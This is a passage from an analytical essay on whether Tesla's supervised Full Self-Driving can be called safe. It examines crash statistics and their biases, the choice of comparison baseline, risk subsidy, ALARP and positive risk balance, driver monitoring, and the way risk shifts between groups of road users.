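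More recent evidence is mixed. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, counted airbag crashes in the reports that Tesla must file with NHTSA. Between January and September 2026 there were 950 with Tesla's driver assistance on, against about 350 a year earlier. Motorhead says that crashes rose faster than miles. It also notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway grew from 36% to 42%, which by itself would raise FSD's overall crash rate by about 7% at 2025 rates. This evidence falls well short of supporting the headline, because even if FSD's crash rate has risen, it would have to triple to match the rate for driving by hand in Tesla's October figures.

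### Easy miles and hard miles

Within each type of road, Tesla's figures don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the driving was, according to the dossier. Suppose, for example, that FSD has no effect on safety, and that on some class of road four-fifths of miles are easy, with 0.5 crashes per million, and one-fifth are hard, with 2 crashes per million. People who drive all of these miles by hand have 0.8 crashes per million. If other drivers use FSD only on the easy miles, its crash rate is 0.5 per million, so it appears to cut crashes by 38%, almost the reduction Tesla reports for local roads.

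The hard fifth would have to be about six times as dangerous as the rest to produce the overall 49% in this way, and about 12 times as dangerous to produce the 69% on main through roads. Drivers would also have to leave FSD off for practically all of that fifth. That seems unlikely if conditions are the only difference between the groups.

The cars and drivers also differ. The FSD figures come only from cars with Tesla's newer computer, Hardware 4, while the 25 billion miles driven by hand appear to come from nearly the whole fleet with active safety features. Many of those miles must have been driven in older cars, and many by people who would never pay for FSD. If easier conditions, newer cars and more careful drivers each lowered the crash rate by just 20%, together they would lower it by 49% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Modest biases could therefore account for the whole gap if they all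 favoured FSD.

Some biases may make FSD look less safe than it is. BGR's *Tesla's FSD Feature May Be Popular With Seniors* mentions an 89-year-old owner who thinks the car drives more safely than she does. In the data Goodall used, drivers aged 75 and over had 58% more crashes per mile than average. If FSD appeals especially to people who no longer trust their own driving, a simple comparison will understate its benefit. Tired drivers who switch it on for the trip home would have the same effect.

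Drivers also choose when to use the system within a trip. Goodall cites a study of Autopilot in which owners often switched it off to change lanes or prepare to leave the freeway, which both carry extra risk. The system's record then includes the easier miles in between, while any crash at the exit is counted as the driver's. FSD changes lanes and takes exits by itself, so the problem is probably smaller now. But if drivers take over whenever a junction looks difficult, dividing the data by type of road won't correct for it, because difficult and easy junctions can be on the same street.

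Tesla's figures for lane changes suggest how different miles driven with FSD and miles driven by hand can be. In about seven weeks in late 2025, cars with FSD had 8 minor collisions during 163 million highway lane changes, while cars driven by hand had 528 during 106 million. The rate per lane change was 99% lower with FSD, although minor highway collisions overall were only 52% lower. Part of the difference in lane changes may be a real benefit of FSD, which monitors all directions at once. But a person may also cross a lane line while swerving to avoid a stopped car, or drift across it while half asleep. If Tesla's records include these as lane changes, FSD's planned manoeuvres are being compared with a group that includes some human emergencies.

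The dossier also reports 74% to 84% fewer activations of automatic emergency braking with FSD. These activations are far more common than crashes, so they give precise results quickly. Fewer of them is a good sign for rear-end collisions in particular. A system that brakes gently and early will rarely trigger emergency braking, but it can still drive through a red light, where there may be no obstacle ahead until a car arrives from the side.

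### Crashes just after a handover

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was on within the five seconds before impact, which may be too short a window. HeadTopics reports that American rules for reporting driver-assistance crashes use 30 seconds, and that Reuters criticized the shorter window because it probably leaves out crashes in which a driver took over after the system failed.

How much this matters depends on what happens in the other 25 seconds. In Wang and Zhou's data, drivers who braked came closest to a collision an average of about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off, so most failed corrections should end in a crash within five seconds. Some will take longer, for instance if FSD stops halfway across a junction and leaves the driver looking for a way out as traffic approaches. A crash ten seconds after the driver took over would be counted as manual driving, which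 would lower FSD's crash rate and raise the manual baseline it is compared with.

A 30-second window has the opposite fault of including crashes that FSD didn't cause. For example, drivers often switch the system off near the end of a trip, and may then scrape a pillar in a car park. Tesla could resolve most of this by publishing how many crashes happened in each second after FSD switched off. If crashes clustered in the first ten seconds or so and then fell to the ordinary rate, the drop would show where the window should end.

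### Deaths are rare and hard to trace

Tesla has long made claims about deaths as well as crashes. *Tesla's Fatal Crash*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, quotes the company as saying in 2018 that a person in a Tesla with Autopilot hardware was 3.7 times less likely to be in a fatal accident. Smith counted 14 deaths in American crashes involving Teslas in 2016 and guessed that the cars had covered 2 billion miles, or about one death per 150 million miles. With so few deaths, chance alone means the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one per 85 million miles, the national average, to one per 260 million. Autopilot may also have been off in most of those crashes.

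Goodall cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock that 100 cars would have to drive day and night for 12.5 years to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate of fatal crashes matched the national average. Detecting a moderate improvement takes far more driving. Researchers at Waymo calculated in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) that a system that cut fatal crashes on American freeways by 25% would need 8.4 to 21.4 billion freeway miles to show the improvement, depending on the city. A system that cut them by 75% would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion.

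According to Tesla Mag, customers have now driven 16.7 billion miles with FSD since its launch, about 10 billion of them outside cities. If FSD prevented three-quarters of fatal freeway crashes, one year of driving should be enough to show it. Smaller effects are still hard to detect, partly because the software changes so often that older miles come from a system that no longer exists.

The greater obstacle now is that outsiders can't reliably count the deaths. Tesla's collision tables don't list them separately, and the company redacts much of what it files with NHTSA. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports on a continuing investigation that has identified individual fatal crashes from the redacted federal records. BGR cites a website that had counted 65 fatal crashes with Autopilot or FSD active by November 2025. That count combines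 two systems and lacks the miles driven with them active, so it can't show whether 65 is high or low.

A drop in crashes that deploy airbags does not show that deaths have dropped by the same proportion. Scanlon and colleagues found that about half of police-reported freeway crashes were rear-end collisions, but only 9% to 23% of fatal ones were. Crashes involving pedestrians, motorcyclists or cars that left the road made up a much larger share of fatal crashes than of police-reported ones. A system could be excellent at keeping its distance in traffic but poor at detecting a person on an unlit road.

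Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) describes a claim that ignores this difficulty. In an email to Swedish regulators, a Tesla policy manager wrote that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries, figures that assumed an FSD Tesla replaced every vehicle in the United States. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, so saving 32,000 lives would prevent about four deaths in five. Nothing in Tesla's collision data supports that reduction in deaths, and even its own comparison with manually driven Teslas shows a smaller reduction in major collisions.

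### Comparing cars that have the system with cars that don't

Another approach is to compare all the crashes of cars that have the system with all the crashes of cars that don't, whether or not the system was on. Because every mile and every crash counts, it no longer matters when drivers switch the system off or who gets the blame for a crash just after a handover. The comparison also suits premise 2 well, because it includes drivers who over-trust the system and the crashes that under-use fails to prevent. But it can only detect the system's effect if that effect is large or the system is used for much of the driving. If owners use a system for 20% of their miles and it halves their crashes on those miles, their total falls by just 10%.

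NHTSA calculated that Teslas had 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles before Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was installed and 0.8 afterwards, a drop of almost 40%. For years, Tesla cited this result, saying that the US government had found that Autopilot reduced crash rates by as much as 40%.

Smith pointed out that NHTSA had compared miles driven before and after Autopilot was installed, not miles driven with it on and off. If drivers used Autopilot for half of their miles, it would have had to prevent 80% of crashes while it was on to cut all crashes by 40%. But about 20% of vehicles in reported crashes are hit from behind, which Autopilot could seldom prevent, so it would have had to prevent nearly every other crash. Smith thought other safety features might explain part of the drop, since Tesla had added automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warnings about half a year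 before Autopilot. Neither Tesla nor NHTSA had released the data, so outsiders could not check. If emergency braking caused most of the drop, crediting Autopilot with all of it would be what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy.

Insurance claims offer evidence that doesn't depend on a carmaker's own records. Lennox and colleagues reviewed studies by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurers' research group, of supervised systems from Tesla, Nissan, BMW and Audi. Each study compared claims for cars with the system to claims for similar cars from the same maker without it. For Tesla, BMW and Audi, at least one type of claim was significantly less frequent in cars with the system, and no type was significantly more frequent. These studies didn't look at whether the system was on. A study of General Motors' Super Cruise did, but it found only eight relevant crashes, too few to show anything.

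Lennox and colleagues conclude that every statistically significant result so far points to fewer crashes. This is evidence against the view that supervised systems have made driving much more dangerous. It is weaker evidence that they help, because the institute tested several types of insurance claim for each car, and one of them could show a drop by chance. People who pay for such a system may also drive more carefully, and their cars may have other safety features that the comparison cars lack. Most of these systems were also much simpler than FSD, so drivers used them mainly where driving was easy.

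Zurich Australia announced in September 2026 that it would offer cheaper premiums to Tesla drivers who use FSD. The discount makes commercial sense if those drivers make fewer claims, whatever the reason. They might make fewer claims because careful people are more likely to use FSD, even if the software prevents no crashes. So the discount doesn't confirm that FSD is safer, although techAU argues that it does because insurers rely on data and not on advertising.

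### What would settle the matter

Tesla holds most of the data needed for a much better comparison. NHTSA requires carmakers to report serious crashes with supervised systems but not the miles driven with them, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the underlying crash data, according to Carscoops. A month earlier, NHTSA had referred questions from Reuters about those claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment.

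Goodall lists what researchers would need from carmakers: anonymous information about drivers, details of when and where they use each system, a consistent definition of a crash, and short samples of ordinary driving to compare with the crashes. Researchers could then compare the same owner's driving with and without FSD on the same stretch of road at the same time of day. That would remove most differences between roads, drivers and cars, but the owner's reasons for using FSD on one evening and not another could still affect the comparison.

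Only an experiment can do that. Tesla could choose owners who don't have FSD, give it free to a random half for a year, and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. On average, the groups would have the same roads, weather, cars and temperaments. The result would include the effects of over-trust, under-use and bad handovers. The experiment would test premise 2 almost exactly as stated.

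The comparison would have to be large, but Tesla says it has more than three million vehicles in the United States. If owners in the first group used FSD for 30% of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, their total crashes would fall by 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this in major collisions, each group would need about 1.3 billion miles, or 130,000 cars driven for a year at roughly 10,000 miles each, the average for a Tesla in the United States. Counting minor collisions too would reduce this to about 32,000 cars per group.

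Even this experiment would be too small to measure deaths, and people who get FSD free might use it differently from people who pay. A rougher test is possible in Europe without an experiment. By late October 2026, ten European countries, including the Netherlands and Belgium, had allowed FSD, while France had not. Insurers could compare how insurance claims for the same Tesla models changed in countries with and without FSD. This would check Tesla's safety claims without relying on its crash counts.

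## Safer than what: the choice of baseline

Suppose someone ran the experiment with free FSD, and the owners who got it crashed 15% less. That would establish premise 2, but crash figures alone can't show that a system that reduces crashes is therefore not unsafe.

Calling something "safer" requires a baseline to compare it with. "Unsafe", by contrast, can mean that a thing fails a fixed standard, as when a ladder rated for 150 kg breaks under someone who weighs 80 kg. It can also mean that a thing is worse than its maker could readily have made it, as when a ladder lacks rubber feet that would have cost almost nothing. We would call that ladder unsafe even though it may well be safer than the stack of chairs its owner would otherwise have climbed.

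Premise 3 therefore needs a further principle to connect the two words. One candidate is that because society accepts the risk of human driving, it must accept anything less risky. But people accept that risk largely because they need to get around and have had no better option, and they don't accept risks that are easy to avoid, such as drunk driving. A more plausible candidate is that a thing is unsafe only if something safer was readily available. Driving by hand is then one of several alternatives, and premise 3 holds only if none of the others is safer than the supervised system.

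*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) lists both GAMAB, which means "generally at least as good as", and ALARP, which requires the maker to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable. A supervised driving system could meet GAMAB and still fail ALARP if its maker left out a reasonably practicable measure that would have reduced the risk further.

### One system and three answers

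With invented crash rates, the same system can look good or bad depending on the baseline:

| | Crashes per 100 million miles | The supervised system's rate by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average car | 200 | 40% lower |
| Same car driven by hand, with emergency braking | 100 | 20% higher |
| Supervised system | 120 | |
| Supervised system with better driver monitoring | 80 | 50% higher |

All three comparisons are correct. Over a billion miles, cars using the system have 800 fewer crashes than average cars, 200 more than the same cars driven by hand, and 400 more than they would have with better monitoring.

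The argument is also ambiguous, because "the human alone" could mean the average driver in the average car or the owner of this car driving it by hand. On these numbers, premise 2 is true if the phrase means the average driver and false if it means the owner. Premise 3 is more plausible if it means the owner, who could get that lower risk just by leaving the system off. Someone who uses the average driver to support premise 2 and the owner to support premise 3 is using the phrase in two different senses.

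Three other baselines are also worth considering: a sober and attentive driver, a human driver whom the machine guards, and the machine alone.

### The average car and the risk subsidy

Tesla's executives use the average driver as their baseline when they say that FSD is up to ten times safer than humans. The company also presented its self-published statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026).

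The average car is a reasonable baseline for asking whether a street would have fewer crashes if cars with the system replaced the present traffic. It's a poor baseline for judging the system itself, because most of the difference may come from the car. Koopman compares using it to boasting that a high school's recent graduates run faster than the general population, which includes people in nursing homes. When Koopman instead used hand-driven Teslas with active safety features as the baseline, the advantage Tesla claimed in November 2025 fell from a factor of 5.9 to 1.8.

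Splitting the national average crash rate by type of road doesn't help much either. Tesla has no comparable national figures for highways and other roads, so it splits the national rate in the same proportions as the rate for its own hand-driven cars. The average car therefore appears worse than a hand-driven Tesla by the same factor on both kinds of road, even if the real factors differ.

In the invented table, the newer car with emergency braking cuts crashes from 200 to 100 per 100 million miles, and the supervised driving system raises them to 120. Someone who sees only the 200 and the 120 will think that the system prevents 80 crashes. Koopman and Widen call this a *risk subsidy*, in which a safety gain from one feature hides the harm added by another. In their example, a fleet of automated vehicles has 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, but emergency braking accounts for the whole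 improvement, and switching on the computer driver makes the car more dangerous.

They suggest that the public might see a safety claim based on a risk subsidy as a misrepresentation. That seems right if the claim is about the system, but it would be too harsh if the claim were about the whole car, since someone who trades an average car for this one goes from 200 to 120.

### A sober and attentive driver

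If the baseline is the average driver, it includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions comparing self-driving cars only with unimpaired drivers, or even aiming for no at-fault losses.

One reason to prefer a sober baseline is that an average baseline lets a machine drive worse wherever people drive worse. Koopman and Widen cite one death per 74 million miles in the United States and one per 192 million in the United Kingdom. A system with one death per 120 million miles in both countries would be safer than the American average but more dangerous than the British one. Roads and traffic differ too, but some of that gap presumably comes from how people drive, and it would be strange if a maker could meet the standard by choosing a country with more drunk drivers.

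The average driver is also an unpersuasive baseline for many people. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a finding by Nees that most people rate their own driving as above average, so "safer than the average driver" doesn't seem to be about them. Most drivers can be safer than average if a few bad ones cause many of the crashes, so this belief isn't necessarily vanity, though people often treat it that way. Suppose that people drive the car in the table attentively for 95% of its miles, with 70 crashes per 100 million miles, and badly for the other 5%, with 670. Nearly everyone is then safer than the average of 100 nearly all the time. A system with 80 crashes would be safer than the average but less safe than the attentive drivers.

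An attentive driver may still be safer with the system on, because the 80 is also an average and includes owners who supervise badly. If we leave impaired drivers out of the baseline, we also have to leave impaired supervisors out of the system's record, and someone who supervises attentively might have far fewer than 80. But leaving impaired people out of both would hide a possible benefit. Koopman notes plenty of anecdotes about drunk people using FSD to get home. The system may be a great improvement if they would have driven drunk anyway, but it is a new danger if they would have called a taxi.

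An attentive driver can also be the baseline for judging a single event. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Koopman proposes that liability for an automated vehicle's crash should depend on whether an attentive, unimpaired "reasonable human driver" could have resolved the situation. By that standard, a machine that sets off at a red light and hits someone has failed, even if it rarely crashes overall.

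### The same car driven by hand

The right baseline for measuring what the system adds is the same car driven without it, since the active safety features work either way. The European Transport Safety Council uses this baseline in its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, which asks for evidence of benefits beyond those of mandatory technologies such as emergency braking and lane departure prevention.

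The choice of baseline greatly changes how much safer FSD appears in Tesla's dossier. On local roads in North America, FSD's major collision rate in 2025 was 71% below that of early Teslas without active safety features, but only 40% below that of newer Teslas with these features driven by hand. The rates in the previous section imply that the early cars had about 2.1 major collisions per million miles, compared with 1.0 for the newer cars driven by hand and 0.6 for FSD. Almost three-quarters of the drop from 2.1 to 0.6 is therefore the difference between the early cars and the newer ones with FSD off. FSD's rate is still lower than that of the newer cars driven by hand, so these figures don't reveal a risk subsidy. There could be one only if easier miles and more careful drivers account for the whole of the remaining gap.

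Evidence from other makers is less favourable. IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation in BMW and Nissan cars prevented more crashes than their crash avoidance features already did. Its president, David Harkey, called such systems a convenience "like power windows or heated seats". *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), the study behind this finding, covered BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019, so it can't show whether much more capable software prevents crashes.

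A system that makes no difference to crashes is a useful test case for premise 3. The driver and machine together crash as often as the driver alone, but it would be odd to call the system unsafe for that reason, just as it would be odd to call heated seats unsafe. A feature can therefore be acceptable without making the car safer than it is when driven by hand, but it must do so to be advertised as a safety improvement.

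### Airbags and what the maker could have done

A system may be safer than the same car driven by hand and still be less safe than it could have been. Suppose the system in the table had 90 crashes per 100 million miles instead of 120. Switching it on would prevent 10 crashes, so there would be no risk subsidy, but better driver monitoring would prevent another 10.

Smith makes this point with airbags. Manufacturers designed early airbags for men of average size, and the bags endangered children and lighter adults. These airbags were unquestionably better than none, but when responsible companies discovered the danger, they designed a second generation that was safer for everyone instead of insisting that the first was good enough. Similarly, Smith wanted Tesla to ask whether it could reasonably have prevented a fatal Autopilot crash, for example by detecting inattention better.

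A defender could reply that early airbags were not unsafe when nobody knew how to improve them. That seems fair, but it makes "unsafe" depend on what the maker knows and can do at the time, not only on a comparison with the past. A monitoring system that was as good as anyone could make in 2015 may be indefensible in 2026, even if the crash rate hasn't changed. The standard should also apply to each improvement separately. If a maker could cheaply remove the sudden starts at red lights, the system's good record on motorways doesn't justify leaving them in.

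The best-known official standard for automated driving, *positive risk balance*, seems at first to support premise 3. It requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm overall than human driving. The standard comes from *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for the German transport ministry by a commission that included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Koopman and Widen write that the German car industry has since used the standard as its guiding principle.

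The commission wrote that licensing automated systems is not justifiable unless they promise less harm than human driving. This makes a positive risk balance necessary, but Premise 3 treats it as sufficient. Koopman and Widen call such a balance necessary but insufficient.

Another of the commission's rules comes closer to premise 3. Under this rule, remaining risks are no reason to keep automated driving off the road if the balance is fundamentally positive, but only if those risks are "technologically unavoidable". Other rules require the technology to prevent accidents wherever practically possible and manufacturers to keep improving systems they have already delivered, where possible and reasonable. In the commission's own airbag comparison, a death caused by an airbag that inflates improperly remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably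 expect to minimize the risk.

The commission was mainly concerned with Levels 4 and 5. But its reasoning about avoidable harm seems to apply at least as well to supervised systems at Level 2, because monitoring gives the maker a way to avoid crashes besides improving the machine's driving.

### Letting the machine guard the human

The maker could also reverse the roles. The human would drive, and the machine would watch and act only when the human was about to crash. This is what emergency braking already does, but a guard could make use of everything that FSD can perceive. The crash rate would then be:

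*(human's rate of dangerous errors × machine's miss rate) + crashes the machine adds*

Suppose a driver would have 200 crashes per 100 million miles without help. Emergency braking that misses half of the driver's dangerous errors and adds no crashes would reduce this to 100, as in the table. A more capable braking system might miss only 30% of the errors and cause five crashes by braking for no reason, for a total of 65, fewer than the 80 with a well-monitored supervised system.

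A machine that missed 30% of dangers would be a terrible driver, but it could still be a good safeguard while a person drives. Its performance wouldn't drop when little happens, as a person's does. This arrangement gives the machine the dull job of watching and leaves the person with driving, which keeps them alert.

Smith suggested in 2018 that a car could still nudge an inattentive driver back from the edge of the lane without keeping itself centred, and slow down automatically without speeding up automatically. The driver would keep the protection but have to pay attention to get the convenience. Tesla's active safety features already include several functions of this kind, such as reducing acceleration at low speed when there is an obstacle ahead and steering the car back if leaving its lane could cause a collision.

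Nobody knows whether a guard based on FSD would do better than FSD. A guard can act only after the human has made an error, while a machine that drives can keep a longer following distance from the start. A guard that stopped too readily at intersections could also get the car hit from behind, and its owner might switch it off. Tesla's comparison of FSD with hand-driven cars doesn't settle the question, because those cars have today's active safety features rather than the best guard Tesla could build. And many owners pay for FSD because they don't want to drive, so a guard would not replace it for them.

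### The machine alone

If the machine would crash less without its human, supervision would be making things worse. In terms of the earlier formula, adding the human helps only if:

*crashes the human adds < machine's rate of dangerous errors × (1 − miss rate)*

Suppose a future machine would crash 40 times per 100 million miles by itself. A human supervisor prevents 20 of those crashes but causes 30 others by overriding the machine wrongly. Driver and machine together then have 50 crashes, half as many as the same car driven by hand. Under Premise 3, this system would count as safe, although removing the human would prevent 10 of the 50 crashes.

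This happens quite often outside driving. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combinations did better than the humans alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

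The average combines cases where the human was better than the AI with cases where the AI was better. When the human was better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over the human. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one experiment, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. But when the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

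Their later review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers and found the same pattern for generative AI. Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the human alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

If FSD alone still drives worse than an ordinary person, supervised driving is more like the bird experiment than the hotel reviews. The negative average then isn't evidence that supervision makes FSD worse today, but it is a reason to expect that it may do so as FSD improves. At that point, comparing supervised FSD only with human drivers could keep a harmful supervisor in place for years.

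The experiments are also unlike driving. In more than 95% of the systems in the first review, the AI gave advice and a human made the final decision, usually without immediate danger. In a supervised car, the machine acts first and the human may have only a second to intervene. The later review found that combinations did better when humans and AI divided the work into separate tasks, though the researchers warn that this association doesn't establish a cause. That finding may apply better to driving, since a car could drive itself on motorways and leave town driving to the human.

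FSD's crash rate without a supervising driver is still unknown, so the inequality can't be evaluated for it. Koopman reports Waymo's claim that its driverless cars have 79% fewer airbag crashes than a human benchmark. This shows that a machine alone can be a serious alternative, though not that Tesla's would be.

### If the safer alternative costs more or annoys drivers

A commenter on *Teslas probably aren't safer when on Autopilot* asked why Tesla should bear any additional burden if Autopilot is "not clearly worse than humans". The question restates premise 3, and a good answer depends partly on how large the burden is.

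In the table, better monitoring prevents 40 crashes per 100 million miles, so a car that covers 100,000 miles with the system on would have 0.04 fewer crashes over its life. If an average crash costs everyone involved $50,000, counting injuries and deaths, the improvement is worth about $2,000 per car. A maker could reasonably refuse to add a $10,000 sensor for that benefit, but not a $100 camera or better software for a camera the car already has. The cost reply can therefore justify rejecting expensive alternatives, but it gives little support to a maker with lax monitoring.

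Drivers may also dislike the monitoring for reasons other than false warnings. Templeton lists privacy among Tesla's possible reasons for resisting it. Tesla similarly argues in its dossier that European rules limit comfort "in ways that prevent adoption" of a system that improves road safety.

This reply fails for the system in the table. That system has 120 crashes per 100 million miles and the same car driven by hand has 100, so crashes fall when annoyed owners switch it off. Under-use is a loss only if the system is safer than the same car driven by hand. The version with 90 crashes meets that condition, and strict monitoring would reduce its crashes to 80. Compared with driving by hand, that version prevents 10 crashes per 100 million miles of use under lax monitoring and 20 under strict monitoring, so strict monitoring would do more harm than good only if it led owners to cut their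 use by more than half.

The reply gets stronger as the system gets better. By Tesla's figures, FSD has about 49% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually on the same mix of roads. Suppose stricter monitoring would remove a fifth of FSD's remaining collisions. The reduction would rise from 49% to 59%, but a fall in use of only about a sixth would cancel the gain. If Tesla's figures are right, the company has a real reason to worry about annoying its customers. To use that reason against a particular monitoring rule, it would need to show how many customers stop using the system because of the rule.

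### Delay

Musk recently wrote that the delay in approving FSD in France "will result in deaths", according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts*. The German commission lends this kind of argument some support, since under one of its rules, introducing more highly automated systems may be ethically required if it prevents harm.

Suppose that the version with 90 crashes is ready now, that better monitoring will take another year, and that owners would drive a billion miles with the system in that time. Waiting would lead to 100 more crashes. With the version in the table, which has 120, waiting would prevent 200. The argument from delay supports selling a system only if we already know that it is safer than the same car driven by hand, which is often what the regulator is taking the time to find out.

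When the system does pass that test, the argument justifies releasing it before it is as safe as it could be, but not leaving it that way. Koopman and Widen go too far if they mean that a maker should always wait until the system meets every other criterion. Tesla can use software updates to improve monitoring in cars it has already sold, so it can release the version with 90 crashes and still owe its customers the one with 80. Waiting would be better only if the maker had no reason to finish the work after the release.

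### Selling safety together with convenience

Smith raised a subtler defence that Tesla had not made at the time: more people may be willing to pay for convenience plus safety than for safety alone. If so, the average car might be the right baseline for some buyers. They would have kept their old cars if the new one had not come with a supervised driving system, so they have emergency braking only because they wanted that system.

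Suppose that a fraction *p* of buyers chose the new car for the system's convenience and would otherwise have kept an average car, with 200 crashes per 100 million miles. The rest would have bought the same new car anyway and driven it by hand, with 100 crashes per 100 million miles. Without the system, the buyers as a group would have 100 + 100*p* crashes per 100 million miles. If they all use the system for every mile, they have 120, so it prevents crashes overall if *p* is more than 0.2, or one buyer in five. If they used it for only half their miles, they would have 110, and *p* would only have to be more than 0.1, or one buyer in ten.

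If enough buyers are like this, the risk subsidy does not make the system harmful on balance, but nobody seems to have measured how many are. The calculation also assumes that the old car leaves the road, when the owner will probably sell it. Traffic as a whole may still become safer if the next owner scraps an even older car, but much of the benefit is lost if the old car adds to the traffic.

Even if the defence succeeds, it does not excuse poor monitoring. The same buyers might accept a car that drives for them on condition that they watch the road, and they would then have 80 crashes instead of 120. The maker would have to argue that this condition would deter them. That could be true of someone who wants to answer email while the car drives, but a supervised driving system cannot safely offer that.

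## When total harm falls but some people are worse off

A supervised driving system could clearly cut deaths compared with the same car driven by hand and still make some group of people more likely to die. Koopman and Widen call this kind of shift in harm *risk transfer*, and they think it can make a system unacceptable even if the system reduces total harm.

In one of their invented cases, automated vehicles halve road deaths, but everyone they harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by an automated vehicle rolling through a stop sign. They also quote Goodall (2021), who doubts in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that a vehicle would be acceptable if it killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though 900 more people would survive.

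The school-bus case and Goodall's case are clearly risk transfers, but the stop-sign case need not be one. If pedestrian deaths fall from 1,000 to 100, almost every pedestrian is safer, even if stop signs have become more dangerous. The stop-sign case seems wrong because of how the remaining victims die.

A supervised driving system could easily shift risk from people in cars to people on foot. The machine may handle other cars better than it handles pedestrians, and in Lee and colleagues' simulator, supervising drivers reacted to pedestrians more slowly than people driving by hand. Tesla's collision figures might not show this shift, because they can leave out crashes with pedestrians.

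Automation can reduce total harm without leaving some groups worse off. Waymo (2025) reports that over 56.7 million miles, its driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists.

### The European rule

An expert group that advised the European Commission recommended in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) that no category of road user, such as pedestrians, cyclists or vehicle passengers, should be at greater risk than under conventional driving. The group defines automated vehicles to include SAE levels 1 to 5, so the recommendation covers supervised systems. The recommendation also applies to each new model or software update, so a maker can't offset a bad update with the good record of its other cars.

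It is very hard to check whether an update has endangered cyclists, because major collisions are rare and those with cyclists are rarer still. Tesla would probably replace the update long before there were enough crashes to tell.

The rule also depends on how finely we divide people. The school-bus system might pass if regulators looked only at pedestrians as a whole, since fewer adults would die on foot. But if they divided people finely enough, they would nearly always find some group that was worse off, such as people who cross one road at dusk. Other groups would appear worse off by chance. If a regulator tested 20 groups whose risk hadn't changed, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there would be a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. It seems best to check groups that people can't easily leave, like children or wheelchair users, and to ignore very small increases in risk.

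### Three complaints

Koopman and Widen argue mainly that the public won't accept risk transfer. They may be right, but the public can reject things for bad reasons, so it's worth asking what the people at risk could fairly complain about. They could say that their risk has gone up, that they never chose the system and gain little from it, or that an attentive human would have avoided the crashes. All three are true in the school-bus case, which makes it a powerful example but also makes it hard to tell which complaint matters.

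To see whether an increase in risk is grounds for complaint by itself, we need to consider people who chose the system. Suppose owners over 75 are slow to take over, so they have four deaths per 100 million miles with the system on and three when driving by hand. Younger owners benefit so much that total deaths fall. If the maker tells the older owners this, they can leave the system off, and those who use it anyway have no more of a complaint than a motorcyclist who knows that motorcycles are dangerous. If the maker publishes only the average, the older owners have a serious complaint, but it's about the maker hiding the risk, not about the increase itself. A grandchild in the back seat has a complaint either way, because the child didn't choose the system.

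Suppose a system halves deaths among car occupants and leaves the risk to cyclists unchanged. The cyclists' lack of consent isn't enough to make the system unsafe, because they never agreed to human drivers either, and the same standard would rule out all driving. Other road users come closest to giving consent when a government that answers to them makes the decision. This is one reason it matters whether cities should be free to restrict automated vehicles in places such as school zones, a question Koopman and Widen leave open.

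The cyclists do have a claim to some of the improvement. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, points out that people who ride in vehicles expose others to a serious risk of injury or death, while pedestrians create no such risk just by walking, and cyclists create little. Berkey concludes that, where possible, people who create risk for their own benefit should bear more of it. The European group similarly suggests comparing each category's share of the harm with its share of time on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of the harm, regulators could require cars to slow down near them or leave them more room. A system that does neither may be unfair to cyclists, but it's odd to call it unsafe if it leaves them no worse off and saves other people's lives.

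Lack of consent matters much more when the risk also goes up, as it does for Goodall's pedestrians. We already accept a similar transfer of risk from large SUVs, which protect their occupants but are more dangerous to people in ordinary cars, and a defender of FSD could argue that we should accept it here too. Berkey answers that we shouldn't accept it so easily, especially when the buyers are mostly rich and the people they endanger can't afford the same protection. Berkey suspects we overlook the problem because making a product safer for its buyer usually makes it no more dangerous to anyone else. Refusing FSD because it transfers risk while ignoring SUVs would be inconsistent, but we could fix that by being stricter about SUVs.

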